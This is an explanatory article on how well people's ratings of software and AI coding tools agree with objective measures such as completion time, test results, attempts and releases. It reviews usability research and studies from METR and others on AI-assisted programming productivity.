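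Noise seems to explain only part of why Hornbæk and Law's correlations were so low. In their data, satisfaction questionnaires that researchers had made themselves had an average reliability of 0.74, and standard ones had 0.81. These figures measure how well the answers on one form agree with each other, which isn't quite the same as whether people would give the same answers on another day. If we take 0.75 for the questionnaires and guess a rather low 0.5 for the times, the observed correlation of 0.196 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.32, which is still modest. Noise will have lowered Sauro and Lewis's correlations too, but their end-of-test questionnaires were fairly reliable, at 0.85 on average. They conclude that unreliability is probably not a major reason for the weak correlations with those ratings.

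Working backwards like this is risky, because the reliabilities are themselves estimates. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80, reported in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation can't be higher than 1.

The formula also accounts only for random noise that is independent in the two measures. User 2 in the invented data might rate just as severely next week, which would make that user's ratings perfectly repeatable, but such differences in severity still weaken the correlation across users. Errors shared by both measures can also make a correlation too strong. A tired user may work slowly and give low ratings, so time and ratings agree for a reason unrelated to the software.

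### How much of the dispute is left?

Sauro and Lewis checked which of their own correlations most closely matched Hornbæk and Law's method. Many of Hornbæk and Law's satisfaction ratings seem to have been collected at the end of a session, so the best match is the correlation between users' average performance and their end-of-test ratings. In the table, a positive correlation means that the two measures agree, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

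| Measures compared | Hornbæk and Law | Sauro and Lewis, closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and time | 0.15 (0.02 to 0.27) | 0.25 (0.11 to 0.37) |
| Satisfaction and errors | 0.20 (0.01 to 0.38) | 0.16 (0.02 to 0.30) |
| Time and errors | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.39) | 0.53 (0.44 to 0.61) |

The two teams disagree little about satisfaction. Both found weak correlations when people gave one rating for a whole session. Sauro and Lewis's much higher headline figures came from ratings given after each task and from averaging over several calculation methods.

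The difference between the two papers' correlations for time and errors is too large to be chance, but it arises mostly because the researchers counted different errors. In ordinary usability tests, errors along the way are far more common than errors in the result. Hornbæk and Law's correlation between time and errors along the way is 0.44, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.57, which includes Sauro and Lewis's 0.53.

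The two collections also differed in their tasks. Sauro and Lewis's mostly had a clear end, such as a submitted report, while Hornbæk and Law's ranged from clicking on targets to editing code and writing essays. By Sauro and Lewis's count, 98% of their tests recorded whether users completed the task, compared with 21% of the studies in Hornbæk and Law's collection. Hornbæk and Law's collection is more relevant to judging a program or an essay, and its few studies of the quality of work found no clear relationship between quality and time.

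The two teams also disagree about whether to combine the measures into a single usability score. Hornbæk and Law argue that this would lose important information, because the measures correlate so weakly. Sauro and Lewis reply that someone choosing between products must eventually weigh all the measures together. They calculate that a single score built from five measures would keep about 54% of their variation.

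But their own analysis gives a good reason to keep the measures separate, because time, errors and completion formed one group and the two kinds of rating formed another. The argument has continued since, with Tractinsky proposing in *The usability construct* (2018) that researchers replace the general idea of usability with several well-defined ones. Lewis replied in *Is the Report of the Death of the Construct of Usability an Exaggeration?* (2018) that the industrial data fit a single idea with an objective side and a subjective side.

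A weak correlation may reflect the limits of the objective measure rather than a fault in the ratings. Sauro describes 26 people who did the same tasks with two web applications for expense reports. They completed 97% of the tasks with one and 89% with the other, but rated the first an average of 82 out of 100 and the second 53. People who need their money back will finish the form however unpleasant it is, so completion rates alone would have shown little of the difference between the two.

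## Do ratings of AI outputs and AI tools match measured results?

Miah and Zhu averaged their student's ratings, attempts and completion times over groups of tasks before comparing them. *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, 2022) compared ratings with test results for each program. In that study, professional programmers at a large technology company rated short Python programs from five AI models, all now long outdated.

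For each program, the programmers saw the task, the tests, the AI's code and a correct solution by a human. They first judged whether the two pieces of code did the same thing, without knowing which came from AI, and the researchers used this as a rating of accuracy. The programmers were then shown which code was the AI's, and rated how useful it would be as a starting point (value) and how much work it would take to correct (effort, where 5 meant no work). All scales ran from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 46 programmers and 290 programs, and each program's scores are averaged across about two people.

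The researchers compared these ratings with two objective measures. One was whether the program passed its tests. The other was edit similarity, which measures how close the AI's code is to the human solution:

edit similarity = 1 − (single-character changes needed / length of the longer program)

For example, if it takes 30 changes to turn the AI's 100 characters into the human's 80, the edit similarity is 0.70.

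Whether the code passed the tests correlated at 0.66 with the programmers' ratings of accuracy and at 0.62 with their ratings of both value and effort. Edit similarity correlated at 0.48 with value and with effort. These correlations are much higher than the roughly 0.2 that Hornbæk and Law found between users' satisfaction and their performance. But the programmers had an easier task, because they were judging a short piece of code with a correct answer beside it.

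The correlation of 0.62 is also closer to the maximum possible than it looks, because a test result can only be pass or fail. Of the 290 programs, 77 passed. If the ratings followed a bell curve and the 77 highest-rated programs were the ones that passed, the correlation would be only about 0.74.

| Average value rating | Passed the tests | Failed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or higher ("somewhat useful" or better) | 75 | 90 |
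| Below 3 | 2 | 123 |

Almost every program rated below 3 had failed. A rating of 3 or higher was much weaker evidence of success, since 55% of those programs had also failed, compared with 73% of all the programs. Similarly, in Sauro's usability tests, very low ratings indicated failure more reliably than very high ratings indicated success.

Many of the 90 favourable ratings for failed programs were probably right, because the programmers were rating the code's value as a starting point. In one of the paper's examples, the AI's code for counting the even and odd digits in a number fails its tests, but taking the number's absolute value first fixes it. A programmer could rightly call that code useful, even though the tests would disprove a claim that it was correct.

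The exact figures may not apply to an ordinary set of programs, because Dibia and colleagues deliberately chose many problems on which the two objective measures disagreed. For the strongest model, these problems made up about 30% of the full collection but two thirds of those in the study.

### Is code valuable because it is easy to fix?

Value ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with effort ratings and 0.87 with accuracy ratings. Dibia and colleagues conclude that programmers care at least as much about saving effort as about accuracy.

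The correlation of 0.94 between value and effort ratings probably overstates how closely the two are related. The same person gave both ratings, one straight after the other, so a generous mood or a misreading of the code would have shifted both. Two people's ratings of the same program differed by 0.89 points on average. If one group had rated value and another had rated effort, the correlation would almost certainly have been lower.

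Nobody in the study edited any code, so the effort ratings are predictions. Surprisingly, they matched test results better than they matched edit similarity. One likely reason is that a passing program may need no changes even if it looks nothing like the human solution, for example because it uses a different method.

The researchers also added the two measures together, counting a pass as 1 and capping the total at 1. The combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with value. They chose this formula after looking at the data, so the improvement might be smaller on new programs.

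Translators face the same problem in post-editing, which means correcting machine translations. *Time Is Effort* (2025) divides post-editing effort into technical (the changes or keystrokes), temporal (the time) and cognitive (the thinking). *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019) adds perceived effort, a rating of how hard a sentence was, or would be, to fix.

The number of keystrokes in an edit can easily be a poor guide to the time it takes. Changing "once a day" to "twice a day" in a medicine leaflet takes a few keystrokes, but the translator may spend a minute checking the original first. Restoring twenty missing capital letters takes more keystrokes but hardly any thought. A translator's rating of perceived effort could therefore match the time well and the keystrokes badly, even if the translator judged the effort correctly.

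*Estimating post-editing effort* treats long pauses as a sign of cognitive effort. It also describes an eye-tracking study by O'Brien in which people looked longer at machine translations that were less similar to a human translation. The *DivEMT* (2022) dataset contains professional translators' editing times in different languages, how much they changed, and their questionnaire answers about what they gained from editing a machine translation.

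### The less popular assistant was faster

To judge whether a tool saved time, a user has to compare how long the task took with how long it would have taken without the tool. This is harder than judging a program they can see on the screen.

For *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues had 243 people, mostly computer science students, solve programming tasks for 35 minutes. Some worked without AI, and the others each used one AI model, either as autocomplete, which suggests code as they type, or in a chat window. Those who used AI then rated its helpfulness from 1 to 10.

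| Model | Average helpfulness | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Seconds per task, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.09 | 15% | −78 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 4.19 | 9% | +10 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 3.3 | 5% | −64 |

Users liked CodeLlama-34b least and accepted its suggestions least often, but they worked faster with it than others did with CodeLlama-7b. Users of the chat version of CodeLlama-34b were 22.8% faster than users of the chat version of CodeLlama-7b (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). People without AI averaged 400 seconds per task, and the speed advantage of CodeLlama-34b users over them could be due to chance (p = 0.12). None of the models clearly increased the number of tasks people completed.

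Users' comments suggest why they disliked CodeLlama-34b, and their ratings may have accurately reflected how annoying it was to use. As autocomplete, it often suggested code that had little to do with what they had already written or was in the wrong programming language. In chat, it took about ten seconds to respond, twice as long as the other two, though Mozannar and colleagues found no significant effect of this delay on performance.

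Acceptance isn't a direct measure of usefulness either. Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion just to see it formatted, then delete it. The researchers also checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code up to a minute later. Those from CodeLlama-34b remained more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which fits the completion times better than acceptance rates do.

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't correlate with their performance. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because it's mainly that two CodeLlama models ranked in one order on helpfulness and the opposite order on time. GPT-3.5, the third model, ranked first on both. The researchers later added GPT-4o, which they tested only in chat. It got the highest helpfulness rating (6.9, compared with 6.3 for GPT-3.5 in chat), but programmers weren't significantly faster with it than with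 GPT-3.5 in chat. Comparing averages for a handful of models also can't show whether the people who found an assistant most helpful were the ones it helped most.

An earlier, smaller experiment had a similar result. Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman (2022) had 24 people each do one programming task with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, and the rest with ordinary code completion. Copilot didn't clearly improve completion time or success. But according to *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (2023), 19 of the 24 preferred it and mentioned "time saving" as a benefit.

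The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a real time saving. The participants also had other good reasons to prefer Copilot, which often gave them a starting point and meant they didn't have to search online. Only their claim about time conflicts with the measurements.

### Slower with AI, but convinced they were faster

The best-known example of this conflict is a study from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used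 Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers forecast that AI would cut completion time by 24%, and after the study they put the reduction at 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. One participant, writing on domenic.me, gives the confidence interval for the slowdown as roughly 2% to 40%, so its size is uncertain.

The developers timed their own work, and their times were reasonably accurate. For the tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% according to the recordings and 24% according to the developers' own times, so timing errors probably don't explain the result. Even though they had recorded these times, the developers misjudged how AI had affected their speed.

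Their forecasts for individual tasks had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. But they misjudged the effect of AI.

A single developer's experience was also a poor guide to that effect. The average participant did about nine tasks with AI and seven without, and the tasks took from minutes to hours. If task times varied by about as much as their average, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the average times with and without AI by about half the average task time. That would easily hide a 19% slowdown, even from someone who kept perfect records. But chance should have made some developers too pessimistic and others too optimistic. Their estimates averaged a 20% saving, so they probably shared a bias towards optimism.

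METR's result concerns the estimates people made when using early-2025 tools, and the slowdown shouldn't be taken as the effect of AI today. METR published a follow-up in 2026. Even in early 2025, the setting was hard for AI, because the developers knew their projects extremely well and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) found that AI tools made Google engineers about 21% faster on a complex task, though with a wide confidence interval.

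### People can underestimate the benefit too

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, found the opposite error. They recruited 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server and offered higher pay for finishing sooner. They gave 45 programmers, chosen at random, access to Copilot. Among those who finished, the Copilot group averaged 71 minutes and the control group 161, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%).

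The Copilot group estimated that the tool had made them 35% more productive. Peng and colleagues compare this directly with the measured 55.8% reduction in time, but a gain in productivity and a reduction in time are different quantities. Someone who is 35% more productive does the same work in about 26% less time, so the programmers' estimate, taken literally, was less than half the measured reduction.

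The programmers in the control group, who hadn't used Copilot for the task, watched a one-minute demonstration and estimated how much it would have helped. Their average estimate was also 35%.

| Study | Estimated benefit before or without using AI | Estimated benefit after using it | Measured change in completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 35% | 35% | 55.8% shorter |
| Becker and colleagues | 24% | 20% | 19% longer |

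In both studies, people who had just used AI gave much the same estimate as people who hadn't used it yet. The estimates were also fairly similar across the two studies, although one tool more than halved completion time and the other lengthened it. People seem to have been reporting what they expected AI to do. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two studies involved different people, tools and questions, and the demonstration could have raised the control group's expectations.

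Using Copilot did affect how much programmers valued it. Peng and colleagues asked for the highest monthly price at which people would want to hear about the tool's release. The average was $27.25 in the Copilot group and $16.91 in the control group. The programmers may have noticed that Copilot was useful without being able to estimate its benefit accurately as a percentage.

### Perceived gains across many studies

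In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants and their users. For the 27 papers that explicitly studied productivity, they separated results based on people's perceptions from results based on objective measures.

| | Positive | No effect | Negative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived (90 results) | 71% | 17% | 7% | 6% |
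| Objective (77 results) | 55% | 30% | 14% | 1% |

Researchers reported positive results more often when they asked people about outcomes than when they measured them. The difference is statistically significant, but Wittig and colleagues call the analysis exploratory because some papers contributed several results. A paper that asks the same 30 people six questions about productivity can add six positive results that aren't independent of one another.

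The way they classified results could also produce part of the gap. When a paper reported a statistical test, they counted a result as positive only if it was significant. For survey percentages, they used the most common answer. A 15% speedup in an experiment too small to rule out chance would therefore count as no effect, while a survey in which 45% felt more productive, 35% saw no change and 20% felt less productive would count as positive. The stricter significance rule probably applied more often to objective results.

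Survey wording can add to this. As Wittig and colleagues point out, someone who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may have seen no change or may have become slower. A survey that uses only such statements can't record a loss of productivity.

A second review, *Vibe Coding* (2026), found a gap of about 70 percentage points between the largest gains, reported by users and companies selling the tools, and the smallest, which were measured independently. According to the review, part of the gap may come from differences in the studies' tools, tasks and time spans rather than from error. Self-reports aren't always higher than measurements. At one organisation in the review, staff reported a 50% gain while the number of finished code changes per engineer rose by 67%, although that count could also rise because people split their work into smaller pieces.

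### Satisfied without saving much time

People can like a tool without believing it saves them much time. In *Beyond the Commit*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 2,898 engineers at the bank BNY Mellon. While 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot, around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and estimated time savings was 0.34. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied but reported saving only about half an hour a week, and more than 100 who reported saving over two hours were neutral or dissatisfied.

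Both answers are self-reports, so the survey can't show whether the engineers were right about the time, but it does show that satisfaction is a poor substitute even for people's own estimates of time saved. Satisfaction scores may also reflect other things that developers at the bank raised in interviews. They gave other reasons to value the tool, such as not having to interrupt colleagues with questions, and talked about frustration, whether AI-written code is easy for others to review, and keeping up their own technical skills.

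People may also fail to notice how their work has changed. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, surveyed 62 developers who used AI. The developers reported gains in productivity but little change in anything else, including how often they edited their code. The researchers also analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers, half of them AI users. The AI users wrote much more code, but also deleted much more and switched between tasks more often.

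The survey and the logs came from different people, so comparing them can't show that the 62 survey respondents were wrong about themselves. The developers in the logs also chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have worked differently for other reasons. Still, developers who judge productivity by how much code is written could easily overlook how much of it they later delete.

In tasks other than programming, too, a session with an AI tool can seem to go better without producing better work. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025) had 20 university students learn how the internet and the power grid work, using ChatGPT for one topic and Google for the other, with up to ten minutes for each. Students' messages to ChatGPT were richer than their searches and showed more awareness of what they didn't yet know. Two outside experts then graded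 the students' essays and found no clear difference between the tools.

This compares the students' behaviour, not their opinions, with their grades. But a teacher who watched the sessions might well have rated the ChatGPT sessions as better for learning, and the essays wouldn't have supported that. With 20 students, the study could have missed a modest difference in either direction.

### Why might people misjudge how much time AI saves?

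Researchers have suggested several explanations, but have tested few of them directly.

#### Less effort feels like less time

Reading what an AI has written may be less tiring than typing and searching. If people judge time partly by effort, an easier task will seem shorter. The general idea is plausible, because the twelve-second menu tasks in Hornbæk's review felt longer with some designs than with others.

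The evidence from AI tools is mixed. Some developers in the METR study said that working with AI felt like less effort, but another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, which suggests that they benefited from it in some way. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), developers who rated their experience with AI more highly also reported larger productivity gains. This correlation could arise because a pleasant experience made people feel productive or because real productivity made the experience pleasant.

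To test this explanation, researchers would have to vary the effort while keeping the time the same. None of these studies did that.

#### People discount the time they spend waiting

A developer who looks at social media while the AI writes code may not count those minutes as work. Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings in detail, which puts a rough limit on how much time could go uncounted this way. When developers were allowed to use AI, they spent about 4% of their time waiting for it and about 9% reviewing and cleaning up its code.

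In the 119-minute task, that is about 5 minutes of waiting and 11 of reviewing. A developer who forgot all 16 minutes would still remember about 103, far more than 80. Waiting can therefore explain only a small part of the error in this study, though it could matter more with tools that work alone for long periods.

#### Nobody sees the alternative

Developers do each task only once, so a developer who finishes in 119 minutes with AI has to estimate how long the task would have taken without it. If they remember the 119 minutes correctly but estimate 149 minutes without AI, they will report a time saving of 20%.

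People may misjudge how much time AI saves because they can't observe how long a task would have taken without it, so they may fall back on what they have heard about AI. This explanation fits the METR data well, because the developers' recorded times were accurate and their conclusion was still wrong. It also fits Peng and colleagues' finding that programmers gave the same estimate whether or not they had used Copilot. But neither study was designed to test it. A direct test would ask people, after each task, how long it had taken and how long they thought it would have taken without AI. If only the second answer was badly wrong, the error would come from how they imagined working without AI.

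#### A lot of code looks like a lot of progress

*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) calculated a perceived productivity score for 623 scientists who write code. The researchers were surprised that the score was substantially related to how many lines of AI-written code the scientists typically accepted at once.

People may feel productive when they see fifty lines appear in a second, whether or not the lines are any good. Or they may accept more lines at once because the AI works well on their kind of problem, in which case they are right to feel productive. The survey didn't measure how much the scientists got done, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

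## How far can attempts, time and test results themselves be trusted?

A disagreement between a rating and an objective measure counts against the rating only if the measure captures the same quality and captures it well. Suppose a program passes all its tests but an experienced programmer gives it 2 out of 5. The programmer may be wrong, or may have noticed a fault that the tests don't cover. The program may also work perfectly but be so badly organised that nobody else could change it. In that case the rating and the test result are both right, because they measure different things.

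### Two raters, two counts

In Miah and Zhu's study, a student decided when a program was good enough, with a limit of ten attempts, so the number of attempts depends on the student as well as the model.

For example, suppose two people ask the same model for a program that reports the average salary in each department. Whenever they reject a program, they simply ask the model to try again, and it gives both of them the same versions in the same order.

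| Version | Fault | Careless rater | Careful rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crashes | Rejects | Rejects |
| 2 | Leaves out employees with missing salaries, without warning | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3 | Warns about missing salaries, but counts some employees twice | | Rejects |
| 4 | None | | Accepts |

The careless rater records two attempts and the careful rater four. Anyone who measured quality by the number of attempts would conclude that the model did better for the careless rater, who ended up with the worse program. If both raters give their final program a 5, the ratings won't show the difference in quality either.

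The limit on attempts also affects the average. Suppose nine tasks take one attempt each and a tenth would take 30. The true average is 3.9 attempts, but with a limit of ten it is 1.9, and with a limit of three it is 1.2. A strict limit can make a model look better by cutting its worst failures short, so researchers need to report both the average and how many tasks people gave up on.

The number of attempts also depends on prompting skill, so fewer attempts don't necessarily mean less work. A user who spends five minutes describing every requirement may get a good program in one attempt, while another sends four short prompts in two minutes.

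Researchers can make attempt counts more comparable by giving everyone the same first prompt and using a fixed set of tests to determine when a task is finished. The counts then depend on how good the tests are instead of how careful the rater is.

### Developers who won't work without AI

Completion time still depends on human judgment, even though a clock measures it. People decide which tasks to time, when to start and stop the clock, and what counts as finished.

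After its early-2025 trial, in which AI made experienced developers slower, METR (2026) ran a larger follow-up with newer tools. It began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. As before, METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task the developers submitted.

| Developers | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the original trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
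| 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals include zero, so neither result clearly shows that AI saved time. METR still thinks that AI probably made these developers faster and that the estimates likely understate the speedup.

The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restriction.

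An experiment can understate the time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks where it helps most. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 5 hours each without AI and 4.8 hours with it, and the other two take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total for all ten from 80 hours to 42.4, a saving of 47%. If the developer holds back the two long tasks, the experiment will show a saving of only 4%, even if every recorded time is correct.

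Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks when METR had barred AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people mostly abandon the tasks that take longest, the times for the finished tasks will make working without AI look faster than it is.

METR's view that the estimates are too low is plausible, but it assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI would speed up most. They may not be able to, since developers in the early-2025 trial were badly wrong about AI's overall effect. METR itself calls the new data very weak evidence about the size of any speed-up.

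#### What counts as an hour of work?

Some developers in the follow-up found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was busy. If a developer starts agents on two tasks at nine o'clock, switches between them, and finishes both at ten, timing each task from start to finish gives an hour each, or two hours in total, although only one hour has passed. Dividing the hour between the tasks gives 30 minutes each. If the developer also spent 20 minutes of that hour reading the news, the active time is 20 minutes per task. A manager waiting for the result cares about the full hour, while an employer paying for the developer's attention may care more about the active time.

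Developers also told METR that the quality of their code, and how much documentation and testing they added, differed depending on whether they had used AI. If a developer takes two hours either way but writes thorough documentation only when AI is available, the times will show no benefit although the work is better. AI could also save an hour because the developer accepted messier code. Comparing times is fair only if the finished work is of equal quality, and somebody usually has to judge whether it is, so the objective measure then depends on a human quality rating.

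#### Faster work on less important tasks

Even accurate completion times can be a poor measure of how much value AI adds. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median estimate was that AI had made respondents three times as fast. The median estimates of how much it had multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question.

METR had expected a difference like this, because AI makes some unimportant tasks quick enough to be worth doing. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days. Compared with doing it by hand, that saves almost two days, but without AI the researcher would never have built the dashboard, and the project may hardly need it. The survey answers are people's own estimates, so they illustrate the distinction but don't show how large the difference really is.

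#### Giving everyone the same task

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids several of these problems. All the participants had the same task, which was to speed up a script for further training an AI model. METR randomly gave each of them one of two AI models and counted only the hours they actively worked. Participants using Claude Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

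Participants couldn't hold back tasks, and nobody had to work without AI. The computer measured the result, which was the script's running time. But the experiment compares two AI models, so it can't show how much faster people work with either one than without AI. It also covers only one task, with an unusually clear goal. A very fast script can still be impossible for a colleague to understand, and neither its running time nor the hours worked would show that.

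### Passing the tests and being accepted

Tests are the usual standard for AI-written code. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, counts a proposed change to the code, or patch, as a success if it passes the project's tests. But the project's maintainers decide which patches to accept, and they consider more than whether the tests pass.

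To compare these two standards, METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR concluded that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

Some of the patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't designed to detect. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't properly fix the problem, so the tests were incomplete even as a measure of correctness.

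The maintainers weren't a perfect standard either. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68%. METR allowed for this by dividing the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, compared with 35 before.

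Maintainers' 68% acceptance rate for good human patches is based on only 47 patches, so it could easily be off by about 13 points in either direction. Even if the true rate is only 55%, a rough calculation from METR's averages still leaves a gap of about 16 points.

Maintainers also scored how close each patch was to being acceptable. The human patches averaged about 90%, so many of the rejected ones were apparently nearly acceptable. A yes-or-no verdict turns a small difference of opinion about style into a complete disagreement. However, METR found a similar gap when it counted every patch that scored above 80% as a success, so borderline verdicts don't explain the result.

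The AI models had only one try in the review, while a human developer can usually respond to a maintainer's comments and submit the patch again. This could have put the models at a disadvantage, so METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of writing acceptable patches. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier.

#### What passing leaves open

METR had made a smaller comparison the year before, in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 tasks from two large software projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then examined 15 of its patches by hand and found none that a project could have used without changes.

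Only four of the 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, three had formatting or similar problems, and two were hard to read or maintain in some other way. One didn't do its main job correctly. The other problems were about as common in the patches that had failed, so the test results were little help in predicting them. The sample is tiny, though, and both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and style.

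The researchers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each of the four patches. The original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average, so the patches could still be useful starting points.

Newer models write much better code, but high scores on standard tests still don't guarantee acceptable work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

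#### When tests are too strict

Tests can also fail good programs. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to check one particular change, and that such tests can reject other valid solutions. For example, a test might require the error message "No salary found" and fail a program that prints "Salary missing", although that message would serve a user just as well.

Tests seem to reject few correct patches in SWE-bench Verified, whose creators had people screen out unfair tests. METR's maintainers looked at some failed patches for 27 of the problems and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. In a collection without such screening, a high rating for a program that failed its tests could more often be correct.

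### Counting code smells

Software can also check code without running it. Paul and colleagues did this in place of manual scoring, using three programs to count code smells in Java code that four AI models had written for 1,000 tasks. The AI-written solutions broke an average of 31.7 rules each, compared with 19.4 for solutions by textbook authors and professional programmers. That is an increase of 63%. (All four models are now long outdated.)

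Indentation accounts for almost four fifths of this difference and about two thirds of the violations in the AI-written code. Without indentation violations, the averages are 10.9 and 8.3, so the first is 32% higher.

Indentation affects readability, but a programmer can correct a whole file with one command. If a rule expects two spaces and a programmer consistently uses four, nearly every indented line is a violation, although the code may be neat. Each of these lines adds as much to the total as a file that the program opens and never closes, which can eventually make the program fail.

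Code with few smells may still not work. Falcon's programs had the fewest smells but passed the tests on only 47% of tasks, while the other three models passed on 68% to 74%. Falcon's incorrect programs also averaged fewer smells than its correct ones (23.7 versus 32.1), possibly because Paul and colleagues counted smells per program, not per line, and a short, unfinished program has fewer places to break a rule.

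Automatic counting still depends on human judgement, because people choose the rules, such as how long a line of code may be. Paul and colleagues describe a study of five AI coding tools in which two people checked a sample of the problems that software had flagged. Both judged the problem to be real in only 62.7% of cases.

Rules of this kind are also poor at checking meaning. Software can easily check that a variable's name begins with a lowercase letter, but it is much harder to check that a variable called "total" really contains a total, which matters more to anyone trying to understand the program. A human rater can judge whether the names make sense, so a readability rating can disagree with the number of code smells.

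### From lines of code to released software

Counting finished work avoids having to judge code line by line, but the result depends heavily on what researchers count. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who had started using AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. This table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

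| What the researchers counted | Amount with AI, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (requests to add changes to a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. If a developer reported that AI had doubled their output, that estimate would seem too low compared with the rise in commits and much too high compared with the rise in releases.

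Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because AI can write code quickly but somebody still has to review it, combine it with other work and prepare the release. In that case the extra code is real, but much of it hasn't been released. Another possibility is that some of the extra lines and commits represent little additional work, because AI tools may use more code for the same feature or save their changes in smaller pieces.

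The developers chose when to adopt AI, so the figures are less trustworthy than those from a randomised experiment. The researchers matched developers on their earlier activity and checked that the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, but someone might start using an AI agent because a busy project is about to begin.

Releases are closer than lines of code to what users care about, but they don't measure quality either. A release can contain a major new feature or one corrected spelling mistake. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at four online stores for apps and other software. The number of new apps had generally grown, but their total use in their first three months hadn't increased in any of the stores. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data fit both explanations, but ratings from people who had tried a random sample of the apps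 would help distinguish between them.

### Matching the measure to the quality

An objective measure can be used to check a rating if it measures the same quality and doesn't depend on the rater's own decisions. Finding such a measure usually takes more work than using the numbers a study has already recorded.

| Rated quality | Measure that could check it | Measure that mostly reflects something else |
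|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a program | Results of thorough tests that the rater hasn't seen | Number of attempts before the rater accepted it |
| Ease of maintenance | Time another developer needs to change the program | Time the original developer took to write it |
| Usefulness as a starting point | Time someone needs to turn it into an acceptable program | Whether the first version passes every test |
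| Time saved by a tool | Completion times for randomly assigned tasks, with work of equal quality | Lines of code written |

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) used completion time to measure maintainability. If code is easy to maintain, a developer who is new to it should be able to extend it quickly. The experiment had 151 participants, nearly all professionals. Some first added a feature to a web application, with or without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned these versions to different developers, who extended them without AI.

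The original developers typically finished about 31% faster with AI. The new developers took about as long whether or not AI had helped to write the code they received, and any difference was small and very uncertain. Completion time therefore reflected two different things, how quickly the original developers could produce the feature and how easy the resulting code was for the new developers to change.

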